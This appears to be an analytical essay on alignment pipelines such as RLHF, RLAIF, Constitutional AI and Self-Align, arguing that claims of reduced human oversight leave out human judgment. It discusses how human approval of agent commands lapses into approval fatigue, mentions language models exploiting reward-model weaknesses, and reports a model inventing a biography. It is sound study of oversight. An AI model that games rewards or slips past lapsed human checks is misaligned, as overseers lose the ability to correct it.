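# Hidden human judgment in claims that alignment pipelines reduce human oversight

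## Where people work in an alignment pipeline, and what papers say they have removed

Among language model developers, alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users want, such as following instructions, avoiding invented facts, and declining to help with a burglary. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model may therefore answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To align the model, developers put it through further stages of training and testing, called an alignment pipeline.

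The best-known pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare model responses and record which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Since 2022, many papers have reported that an AI model can make them instead, and some describe the result as training with very little human oversight or no human data.

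People also exercise judgment at other points in a pipeline. They write the AI judge's instructions, choose which version of the model to keep, and decide what counts as a good result. Papers mostly disclose this work in their methods sections and appendices, so it is hidden only in that the headline claim leaves it out.

### An RLHF pipeline, step by step

The pipeline behind InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is a convenient example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in some detail. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still presents it as the canonical recipe, although current pipelines have many more rounds.

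A good deal of human work came before any training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, onboarded the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

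**Prompts.** A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. Most of OpenAI's prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a public test page. The contractors wrote the prompts for the first versions, because few people were then typing instructions into GPT-3. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with worked examples, and some followed use cases that companies had described when they applied for access. The researchers removed near-duplicates, limited each user to 200 prompts and filtered personal information out of the training set.

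**Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to imitate demonstrations, which were examples of good answers that the contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning. Writing the examples is laborious, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

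**Preference labels.** A preference label records which of two responses is better. In the next step, contractors ranked several model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. Ranking K responses settles K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single ranking yields 6 to 36 preference labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

**The reward model.** A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. Given a prompt and a response it returns a number, r. The usual training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

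P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to pick either one, and if A scores 2 points higher, a person would pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Nobody labels anything at this stage, but researchers still make choices. For example, Ouyang and colleagues chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters after finding that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

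**Reinforcement learning.** The language model now writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximizes is roughly

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. As Liu and colleagues explain, the reward model is imperfect, and without a penalty the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses and not get any better. Researchers set β, the strength of the penalty. The 31,000 prompts carry no human labels at all.

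**Checkpoint choice.** Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers have to choose one to use. By the standard measure of error, Ouyang and colleagues should have stopped supervised fine-tuning after one pass through the data. They continued for 16 because they had found that longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, and they selected the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score. The selection rule was automatic, but it depended on human judgment because the reward model was trained on contractors' rankings.

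Contractors also judged the finished models. They compared outputs on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences. The researchers decided that contractors should put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues write that the preferences the finished model reflects are those of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

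### What AI feedback takes over

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, is the same procedure as RLHF, except that a model supplies some or all of the preference labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They point out that RLHF had already partly replaced people with a model, which supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. People still provided the tens of thousands of labels that such a model typically learns from.

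In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe how a model produces a preference label. The judge model, which does the labelling, receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses numbered 1 and 2. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to answering "1" and "2", and that pair of numbers, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is the label. Because judge models tend to favour a response for its position, the researchers run every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. A reward model then trains on the labels, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. Lee and colleagues also tried doing without a separate reward model by having the judge model score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning.

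In its basic form, RLAIF automates only preference labeling. Prompts, demonstrations, training settings, checkpoint choice and evaluation stay with whoever did them before, unless developers automate those steps separately. Constitutional AI, for example, also used a model to draft and revise the responses for supervised fine-tuning. RLAIF also adds a job, because someone has to write the specification, which consists of the principles, prompts, worked examples and rubrics that define what the judge model should prefer.

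AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback and quicker to change. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label costs less than a cent. When developers change their minds about what they want from a model, they can edit a specification in an afternoon, whereas with RLHF they would have to collect new labels. Lambert still thinks AI feedback has clearly not completely replaced human data, which many companies regard as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased.

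Another motive comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily check. Its advocates want less human labelling per decision because labels are expensive and slow to collect, and because people may soon be unable to give good ones on some tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, starts from the premise that high-quality human supervision is "difficult or impossible" to get for models with superhuman capabilities.

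This last motive is a reason to use human judgment more carefully, but not obviously a reason to eliminate it. Bai and colleagues describe their aim as "a smaller quantity of higher quality human supervision", and say that in the longer term they want to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it. They also warn that automating more of the decisions could obscure how a system makes them.

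### The wording of the claims

The abstract of the Constitutional AI paper states that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles", a sentence that later work echoes and that explains the method's name. The preceding sentence limits the claim to harmlessness by specifying that the training used no human labels "identifying harmful outputs". Human preference labels for helpfulness stayed in the pipeline, and crowdworkers compared the finished models. Even for harmlessness, the paper's description of the method adds to the human input, which consists of the principles "along with a small number of examples used for few-shot prompting". These are worked examples placed in the judge model's instructions. The abstract ends with the more modest claim that the methods need "far fewer human labels", which is a comparison and much easier to defend.

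*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents Self-Align, a method in which a pretrained model generates its own training examples under a set of written rules. The paper reports "fewer than 300 lines of human annotations", made up of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples, and describes the process as virtually annotation-free. This is the most informative of the early claims because it shows what the total includes.

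Sun and colleagues' comparison of Self-Align with other systems is harder to interpret. They list InstructGPT at 77,000 annotations, which is the sum of its three sets of prompts (13,000, 33,000 and 31,000). The last set has no human labels, and the middle one has far more than 33,000, since each ranking produces at least six pairwise comparisons. A "line" in Self-Align may be a principle that its authors thought about for a day, while an "annotation" in InstructGPT may be a prompt that a customer typed in a few seconds for reasons of their own. The gap between the two systems is surely large, but the ratio of 77,000 annotations to 300 lines doesn't measure it.

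Lee and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2023, make the broadest of the three claims. They conclude that AI feedback can substitute for RLHF and that it "does not depend on human annotation". They tested this on three tasks, using human evaluators. In summarization, evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to a supervised fine-tuned one 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for RLHF. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 per cent, and neither task showed a statistically significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 per cent of RLAIF responses harmless, against 76 per cent of RLHF responses. Lee and colleagues probably mean that the labels used to train the reward model don't depend on human annotation. The study as a whole did, both to choose the prompts for the judge model and to show that RLAIF works.

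Claims of this kind have since become stronger. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a training method in which one model sets and solves its own problems, and claims that this "eliminates the need for any human-curated data". The problems are coding tasks, so running the code can show whether an answer is right. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to open-ended tasks, where they say human preference defines quality. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores the answers and improves during training.

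The Judge improves using preference pairs that, Chu and colleagues write, arise "entirely within the closed loop, without external supervision". No person or outside model ranks the responses; their order depends on how each was produced. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the Solver gave in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points over the alternatives on three benchmarks of open-ended tasks, and training continued to help for at least ten rounds.

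The result is real, and the claim describes the pairs accurately. However, the Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, so it already has a good deal of preference built in before the loop begins. The rule that a Solver's answer beats a Challenger's is also a human judgment about quality, which the researchers made once and used to label every pair of that type.

"Oversight", "annotation", "human-curated data" and "external supervision" mean different things, and a pipeline can go without one while depending heavily on another. Which human contributions does each paper's claim cover, and which does it leave out?

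## Labour, information and control are different quantities

"Human oversight" means different things in different papers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2022 that a list of principles was the only human oversight, referring to what people put into training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that AI agents "act with less human oversight". An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code and running it, and the concern is that nobody checks each step.

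*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces a related phrase, "human in the loop", to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human's job is to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorize consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply training data. Today one person may do all three jobs, which makes the meanings easy to confuse.

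Labour is the number of hours people work. Information is how much their input determines about how the system should behave, measured in bits. Control is their ability to notice what the system does and correct it.

Some writers use "oversight" to mean the information people supply. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) counts people's data contributions as part of oversight because they influence what AI systems learn, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as moving oversight from labelling single data points to writing general rules. Work on deployed systems usually uses the word to mean control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025)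 repeats four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to change what happens, access to what the system is doing, self-control, and fitting intentions. Producing training data is not one of them. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises people's increasing tendency to confuse a feedback loop with a control process.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the most useful test for telling labour, information and control apart. A person is a gate if the system can't produce an output without them, and a switch if the system runs by default but they can stop it, change its output or override it. They write about running systems, but the test also applies to training. A contractor who labels responses for RLHF is a gate, because there is no reward model without labels, but being necessary doesn't give the contractor any power to halt the training or object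 to the result.

### Labour and control come apart

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software site Hyrax, human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier blocked 937. The reviewers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but the decline fits what its engineers describe in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as approval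 fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying attention. By the standard of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), approval that has become routine provides no oversight.

Users treat plans differently from commands. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but there are far fewer plans and each one governs many later actions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share passes 40 per cent by the time they have had 750 sessions. Over the same span, their interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users thus approve less and correct more, although the extra interruptions could simply mean that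 more goes wrong when nobody approves each step.

Control can also rise while labour stays flat. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and asked others to find everything wrong with them. Working alone, the second group found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time. When they could also read eight criticisms written by a model, they found it 45 per cent of the time, and took hardly any longer. (The model had needed a great deal of human work beforehand, including thousands of human-written criticisms to learn from.)

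Two systems with the same error rate can need very different amounts of human review, because reviewers save time only if they can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions about patients' medical records, with people reviewing some of the answers. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. Raising each to 76 per cent required people to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

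### How much information a label carries

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A preference label carries at most one bit, and less if someone could have guessed it. It carries less again if the labeller sometimes gets it wrong. For a label that is right with probability p, the information about which response is really better is

I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

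A binary label that is always right carries 1 bit of information, one that is right 85% of the time carries 0.39 bit, and one that is right half the time, like a coin toss, carries none.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is realistic. Saunders and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on about 75 per cent of comparisons. Two people who are each right 85 per cent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², which is 0.745. By the same reasoning, the 73 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies an accuracy of about 84 per cent. These calculations assume that each comparison has a right answer, so they don't apply where people disagree only because their tastes differ.

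Counting labels can overstate the information in another way. In InstructGPT, a ranking of nine responses counts as 36 pairwise labels, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. Many of the 36 labels follow from the others, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C.

Suppose an RLHF pipeline uses 50,000 human labels, which is within the usual range. Bai and colleagues replaced such labels for harmlessness with 16 principles during the reinforcement learning stage. The principles total about 2,300 characters, or roughly a page. The information in a character of English depends on how well a reader can guess it from the text before it, so the table uses both a low estimate and the eight bits that a character takes up in a plain text file.

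| Human input | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labels | always right | 50,000 |
| 50,000 labels | right 85 per cent of the time | 19,500 |
| 16 principles | 1 bit per character | 2,300 |
| 16 principles | 8 bits per character | 18,400 |

Replacing the labels with principles cut the number of human harmlessness labels from 50,000 to zero. On the low assumption, which is the more sensible one, it reduced the information humans supplied about harmlessness only by a factor of about eight. The true reduction is probably larger, because several of the principles have much the same content. But the count leaves out the worked examples in the judge model's prompt and the 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues kept. At 0.39 bit each, those comparisons contain about 53,000 bits, more than twenty times as much as the principles.

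Labour falls far more steeply. Saunders and colleagues note that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields one bit. At three minutes each, 50,000 comparisons take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and supply about 8 bits an hour. Someone who writes a page of principles in an hour supplies 2,300 bits. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models should learn from what people write as well as from which answer they pick.

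None of this shows which input matters more. Bits measure how many possibilities a message rules out, regardless of what depends on them. Bai and colleagues' judge model produced 182,831 labels, each using one of 16 principles drawn at random. Changing "less harmful" to "more harmful" in one principle would therefore affect about 11,400 labels. Reversing one human label out of 50,000 would have no detectable effect. Extra bits can also have little effect. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the earlier, supervised stage, harmlessness scores barely changed.

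The principles are short because the judge model already knows a lot. Under one of them, the judge picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. This instruction is useful only to a model that has read millions of pages about such people. The number of labelled examples an instruction can replace therefore has to be measured and can't be worked out from its length. Bai and colleagues note that the principles involve so few bits that they are worth studying carefully. That seems right, since a mistake in a page of rules affects much more than a mistake in a label.

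### Three cases

Suppose two teams end up with the same rule, "choose the less harmful response, but avoid ones that sound preachy". The first team writes it in an hour and never looks at it again. The second begins with "choose the less harmful response", trains a model, reads a few hundred of its outputs, finds them preachy and adds the second half. It keeps checking the rule this way for months.

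Both teams give the judge model the same sentence, and therefore the same information, but the second team has done hundreds of hours more work and is the only one that has exercised control. Baum and Laux make the same distinction. They allow that people can control a system through rules set in advance, but only if they can inspect how it behaves and revise the rules accordingly; otherwise, setting the rules is design rather than control.

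Bai and colleagues were closer to the second team. They found that too much training made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses, and judged by reading outputs that this helped. The published list includes the new wording but doesn't show how many outputs somebody read to arrive at it.

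In the second case, a researcher tries 20 versions of a judge model's prompt, reads 50 outputs from each and keeps the version whose outputs look best, without recording any labels. Choosing one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, although the researcher read 1,000 outputs to make the choice. The researcher can truthfully report no human labels, but would have to report 1,000 for the same prompt if they had clicked "good" or "bad" after each output. The researcher has real control over the judge without providing labels, but that control depends on one person's sense of what looks right, which nobody else can check.

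The third case is a pipeline that costs almost nothing to run. Someone writes a page of rules in an afternoon, a judge model does the labelling, and each new version of the model goes straight to users. No one reads the outputs and no one has the authority to stop the process. Labour and control are both low, but the first doesn't cause the second. If the company hired a thousand labellers and fed their labels into the same pipeline, labour and information would both rise sharply, but control would stay the same because still no one could stop the process. The labellers could easily create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about, which arises when people are given responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

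The remedy would take little labour. One person who reads a sample of outputs each week and can hold back a release would add more control than all the labellers do.

### From fewer labels to less oversight

Many people reason that a pipeline with fewer human labels must have less human oversight. With control as the meaning of oversight, and with every step written out, the argument runs:

1. The new pipeline uses fewer human labels than the old one.
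2. People who label responses have a chance to notice bad ones and mark them down.
3. People gain no other chances to notice and correct bad behaviour that would make up for the ones they lose.
4. Therefore, people are less able to notice and correct what the system does.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is true of RLAIF more or less by definition.

The second claim is true but weaker than it looks. The unaided labellers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment missed the planted flaw nearly three times out of four, though their whole task was to look for flaws and they had no time limit. A labeller who compares two responses also has to pick one, which rewards an invented fact if both responses contain one. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, make a similar objection to asking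 for the "less harmful" response, which may still be harmful.

The premise that fails is the third, which people usually leave unstated. Developers can read samples, test the model, revise the principles and refuse to release the result, though not all of them do. The premise holds for the pipeline that nobody can stop, but only for reasons unrelated to its labels.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues come close to making this argument. They write that a major point of these training methods is to reduce the explicit human input that goes into the reward model, and that this leaves fewer chances to detect and address false outputs. This is correct about labelling, but applying it to oversight in general requires the third premise, which they don't argue for. Elsewhere they seem to accept that a little labelling can provide a lot of oversight. They describe an earlier method for games and robotics,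 in which people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of an agent's interactions, as an efficient way to exercise human oversight.

Papers that advertise reduced oversight as a saving make the same unsupported inference as critics who call it a loss. Both infer the reduction from the smaller number of human labels, which doesn't show whether anyone can still correct the model.

### What a page of principles lets people see

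Bai and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to make human supervision more effective. People can read a short list of principles, which is a large advantage. Bai and colleagues point out that human labels often stay private, and that even published labels reveal little about what a model is learning to do, because nobody can feasibly understand or summarize so many.

Anyone can read the 16 principles in a few minutes. One favours the response closest to what Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and another favours the more "family-friendly" response. A reader who thinks an assistant for adults needn't be family-friendly can object and suggest different wording. The same preference might well be present in 50,000 labels, but a critic would struggle to find it there, let alone propose a change. Bai and colleagues add that developers have to choose some principles,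 even if they leave them implicit.

This is a good argument about control over what the model is trained towards. The contrast with labels has become less sharp since 2022, because researchers have been working on ways to describe the contents of preference data in words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred, and then editing it. The paper cites similar 2025 work by Movva and colleagues.

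A bigger difficulty is that people can read the principles but still can't tell how the judge model applies them. The 182,831 labels it produced are no easier to take in than human labels. Wisdom, politeness and friendliness can conflict, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues observe, and the list doesn't specify which should take priority.

Bai and colleagues hoped that models could help by writing out their reasoning, but their results are a little discouraging. In the supervised stage, a model criticized its own response and then revised it. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. With the largest models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. So a model can write a readable reason that has little to do with the improvement.

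This gives some substance to Bai and colleagues' warning that automation may obscure decisions. They also warn that, by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to train and release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, and that such models may fail in unforeseen ways. This second warning bears directly on the third premise. Labelling is a slow and unreliable way to find out what a model does, but somebody has to look at the outputs to do it. A company that saves 2,500 hours of labelling can spend some of them reading its model's outputs, but the method doesn't require it to.

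## Judgment in written principles, prompts and rubrics

A judge model reads its instructions and the responses as one piece of text. Bai and colleagues gave theirs a conversation, one principle, two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". They based each label on the probabilities of the two letters. Swapping one principle for another changes the text that the model continues, and therefore those probabilities, without changing the model itself.

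A few sentences can replace many labels because labels convey a preference only indirectly. Suppose people prefer answers that a ten-year-old could follow. A single label records which answer they chose, but they might have chosen it because it was shorter, friendlier or more accurate, and a reward model needs many more labeled pairs to rule those explanations out. The instruction "choose the answer a ten-year-old could follow" rules them out immediately, provided the judge model has already learned what ten-year-olds can follow.

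### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this exchange rate for text classification. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the researcher adds a new output layer with one output per category, and the layer has to learn from labelled examples what the categories are. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the researcher turns the task into a sentence with a gap. For a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the model might read a passage about posthumous marriage, then "can u marry a dead person in france?", then a gap. Filling the gap with "Yes" counted as true and filling it with "No" counted as false. (The answer is yes.)

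Both versions trained on the same labelled examples, beginning with 10 and going up in steps to the whole dataset. Le Scao and Rush ran everything four times, for 1,892 training runs in all, and drew a curve of accuracy against number of examples for each method. At any given accuracy, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of extra examples that ordinary fine-tuning needs to catch up. They averaged that distance over the accuracies that both methods reached:

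average advantage = (1 / (a₂ − a₁)) · ∫ [ n_ordinary(a) − n_prompt(a) ] da, taken from a₁ to a₂

Here n(a) is the number of examples a method needs to reach accuracy a, and a₁ and a₂ are the lowest and highest accuracies that both curves cover. The integral is the area between the curves, and dividing it by a₂ − a₁ gives the average gap between them, measured in examples. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning needed 300 examples to reach 70 per cent and 900 to reach 80 per cent, while the prompted model needed 100 and 500. The gap would grow from 200 examples to 400 and, if the curves were straight lines between those points, would average 300.

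A control experiment replaced the answer words with random first names, so that the model had to learn which name meant yes.

| Task | Advantage of the prompt, in examples | Advantage with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | not tested |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| WSC | 281 ± 137 | not tested |
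| CB | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

The median advantage is 285 examples, so "hundreds" is a fair summary for most tasks. The advantage is much larger on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but its 3,506 examples are still less than 1 per cent of the 392,702 labelled examples in that dataset. The prompt made results worse on WiC, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The ranges for COPA and MultiRC are so wide that the true advantage could be close to zero.

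The control suggests that only part of a prompt's value comes from its meaning. On MNLI, the prompt kept nearly all its advantage with names as answers, so it probably helped there mainly by putting the task into the gap-filling form used in pretraining. On CB, which has only 250 examples, the advantage fell from 90 to 12, and on RTE the prompt with names did worse than no prompt. Meaning seems to matter more when labels are scarce, and a judge model that receives a principle but no labels is an extreme case.

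Le Scao and Rush took several prompts for each task from earlier work, and all these figures use the prompt that performed best, along with the best run at each amount of data. The figures therefore show the value of a good prompt to someone who already knows which prompt is good. Identifying that prompt takes labelled examples, which the figures don't count. The omission probably matters little in this experiment, because results usually varied less between prompts than between runs of the same prompt. BoolQ with very few examples was an exception, with one prompt clearly ahead of the others.

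The figures don't carry over to judge models, which are far larger and often get no training on the task. The closest evidence in the Constitutional AI paper is a test on 438 pairs of responses, where Bai and colleagues compared prompted language models with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest prompted models, with 52 billion parameters, were becoming competitive when they reasoned step by step, and the trend suggested that larger ones would catch up. If so, the same sentence can replace more labels when it is given to a better model, which means that much of what replaces the labels is the model rather than the sentence.

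### What went into Constitutional AI

The table lists the main inputs that Bai and colleagues report. It leaves out settings, such as a cap on how confident some of the judge's labels could be. It also leaves out the instructions to the people who rated the models, and those instructions had changed since earlier work.

| Input | Supplied by | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for criticizing and revising responses | researchers | 16 |
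| Principles for labelling pairs of responses | researchers | 16 |
| Worked examples of a criticism and revision | researchers | 5 |
| Worked examples of labelling with reasoning | researchers | 6 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful responses | crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Helpfulness comparisons for training | crowdworkers | 135,296 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for training | judge model | 182,831 |
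| Helpfulness comparisons for testing | crowdworkers | 10,274 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for testing | crowdworkers | 8,135 |
| Test pairs with a known better response | researchers | 438 |

Bai and colleagues write that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. The table counts only the final versions, after the researchers rewrote principles to make the assistant less harsh.

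The worked examples settle questions that the principles leave open. In one, someone asks about the weakest points of the human body. The example's reasoning defines "harmless" as avoiding details on how to attack people, and it picks the response with less of that detail. In another, both responses give dangerous information, and the reasoning favours the one that mentions the practice is illegal, although no principle on the list mentions disclaimers. Anyone who wanted to know what the judge model would reward would have to study the examples as well as the principles.

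One of the five worked criticisms states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned". This was part of the model's instructions, yet the finished assistant still advised people against crime. That fits the idea that a specification mostly prompts a model to use what it has already learned.

Crowdworkers wrote the 42,496 provoking prompts while trying to bait a model into saying something harmful, an exercise called red teaming. A model then generated another 140,335 by imitating them. The prompts don't label any outputs as harmful, so they are consistent with the abstract's claim that training used no human labels identifying harmful outputs. But they do carry human judgment about harm, because they focus training on situations where harmful outputs are likely.

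Bai and colleagues also used human labels of harm to evaluate their method, though these labels never became part of the reward. They scored responses with preference models trained on human harmlessness comparisons to test whether more principles, more rounds of revision or written criticisms made the responses less harmful. During reinforcement learning, they tracked harm with another model, trained on crowdworkers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

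The headline claim is therefore true of harmfulness labels but false of the whole pipeline. No person labelled an output as harmful for the final assistant to learn from, and crowdworkers still preferred it to assistants trained on such labels. However, people supplied 43 per cent of the comparisons used to train the final preference model and more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the results. Bai and colleagues expect that later work could also do without human feedback for helpfulness.

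The narrow reading is enough for someone asking whether a model can judge harm well enough to train another model. Someone budgeting for this kind of assistant needs the wide reading, and the sentence about a list of principles would badly mislead them.

### What went into Self-Align

Sun and colleagues started with LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model with no alignment training, whereas Constitutional AI started with an assistant already trained with RLHF. Their claim of minimal supervision is stronger in one respect, because their starting model was not trained on human preference labels.

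Sun and colleagues started with 195 seed prompts. They took 175 hand-written instructions from an earlier project called Self-Instruct and wrote 20 more about things that a model can't know or may get wrong, such as the weather or the next election. The model used these to generate about 367,000 new prompts, then answered them with the 16 principles and 5 worked examples in its prompt. A filter left 258,878 prompt-response pairs for fine-tuning.

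The researchers brainstormed the principles, drawing on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and published findings about which instructions improve a model's answers. One rule, for instance, is to reason step by step. It takes a few seconds to write down, but other people had already run the experiments showing that it improves answers.

In preliminary tests, the fine-tuned model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without answering the question. The recitation isn't very surprising, because under rule 8 the assistant should "recite related paragraphs" when a question concerns something in its knowledge bases. To address both problems, Sun and colleagues wrote a long "verbose" prompt describing an assistant that gives extensive and detailed responses. The model answered the generated prompts again with this description, and Sun and colleagues then trained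 the final model, Dromedary, on the resulting 358,777 responses.

People had to read the outputs to find these faults and decide that users want longer answers. After this step, Dromedary wrote better full-length answers but was slightly worse at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, with accuracy falling from 85 to 83 per cent. Sun and colleagues call this a "verbose tax". The step also did not remove the Wikipedia habit. When they asked Dromedary about the weather in New York, it gave the city's population and land area.

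Another failure shows that a clear rule about admitting ignorance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, even with a matching example. In one of the five worked examples, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun (the paper's lead author) is, and the assistant replies that it doesn't have information about every person in the world. Asked the same question after training, Dromedary invented a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966.

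The count of "fewer than 300 lines" excludes the verbose prompt and 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from another project, that taught Dromedary to identify itself correctly. For one benchmark, Sun and colleagues added two more example conversations to Dromedary's prompt to improve its answers.

Their table's comparison of these lines with other systems' annotations is fair for some rows but not others. It lists Alpaca, another assistant built on LLaMA, with 52,000 annotations, all of which an OpenAI model produced. Alpaca and Self-Align started from the same 175 hand-written instructions. If we count only text that people wrote for the purpose, Alpaca needed less than Dromedary. Sun and colleagues reasonably object that Alpaca depends indirectly on the human feedback behind the OpenAI model. That is a good reason to list the dependence, but the number 52,000 doesn't measure it.

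The fairest comparison is with Dolly-V2, because people wrote the text being counted in both cases. Databricks employees wrote 15,000 prompts with responses for Dolly-V2. Self-Align used 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 examples, a total of 216 items, or about a seventieth as many. Adding its 910 identity pairs, which probably took little thought, raises the total to 1,126, or about a thirteenth. Self-Align clearly required much less human writing, but the ratio changes about fivefold depending on whether the identity pairs are counted.

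### Rubrics as rewards

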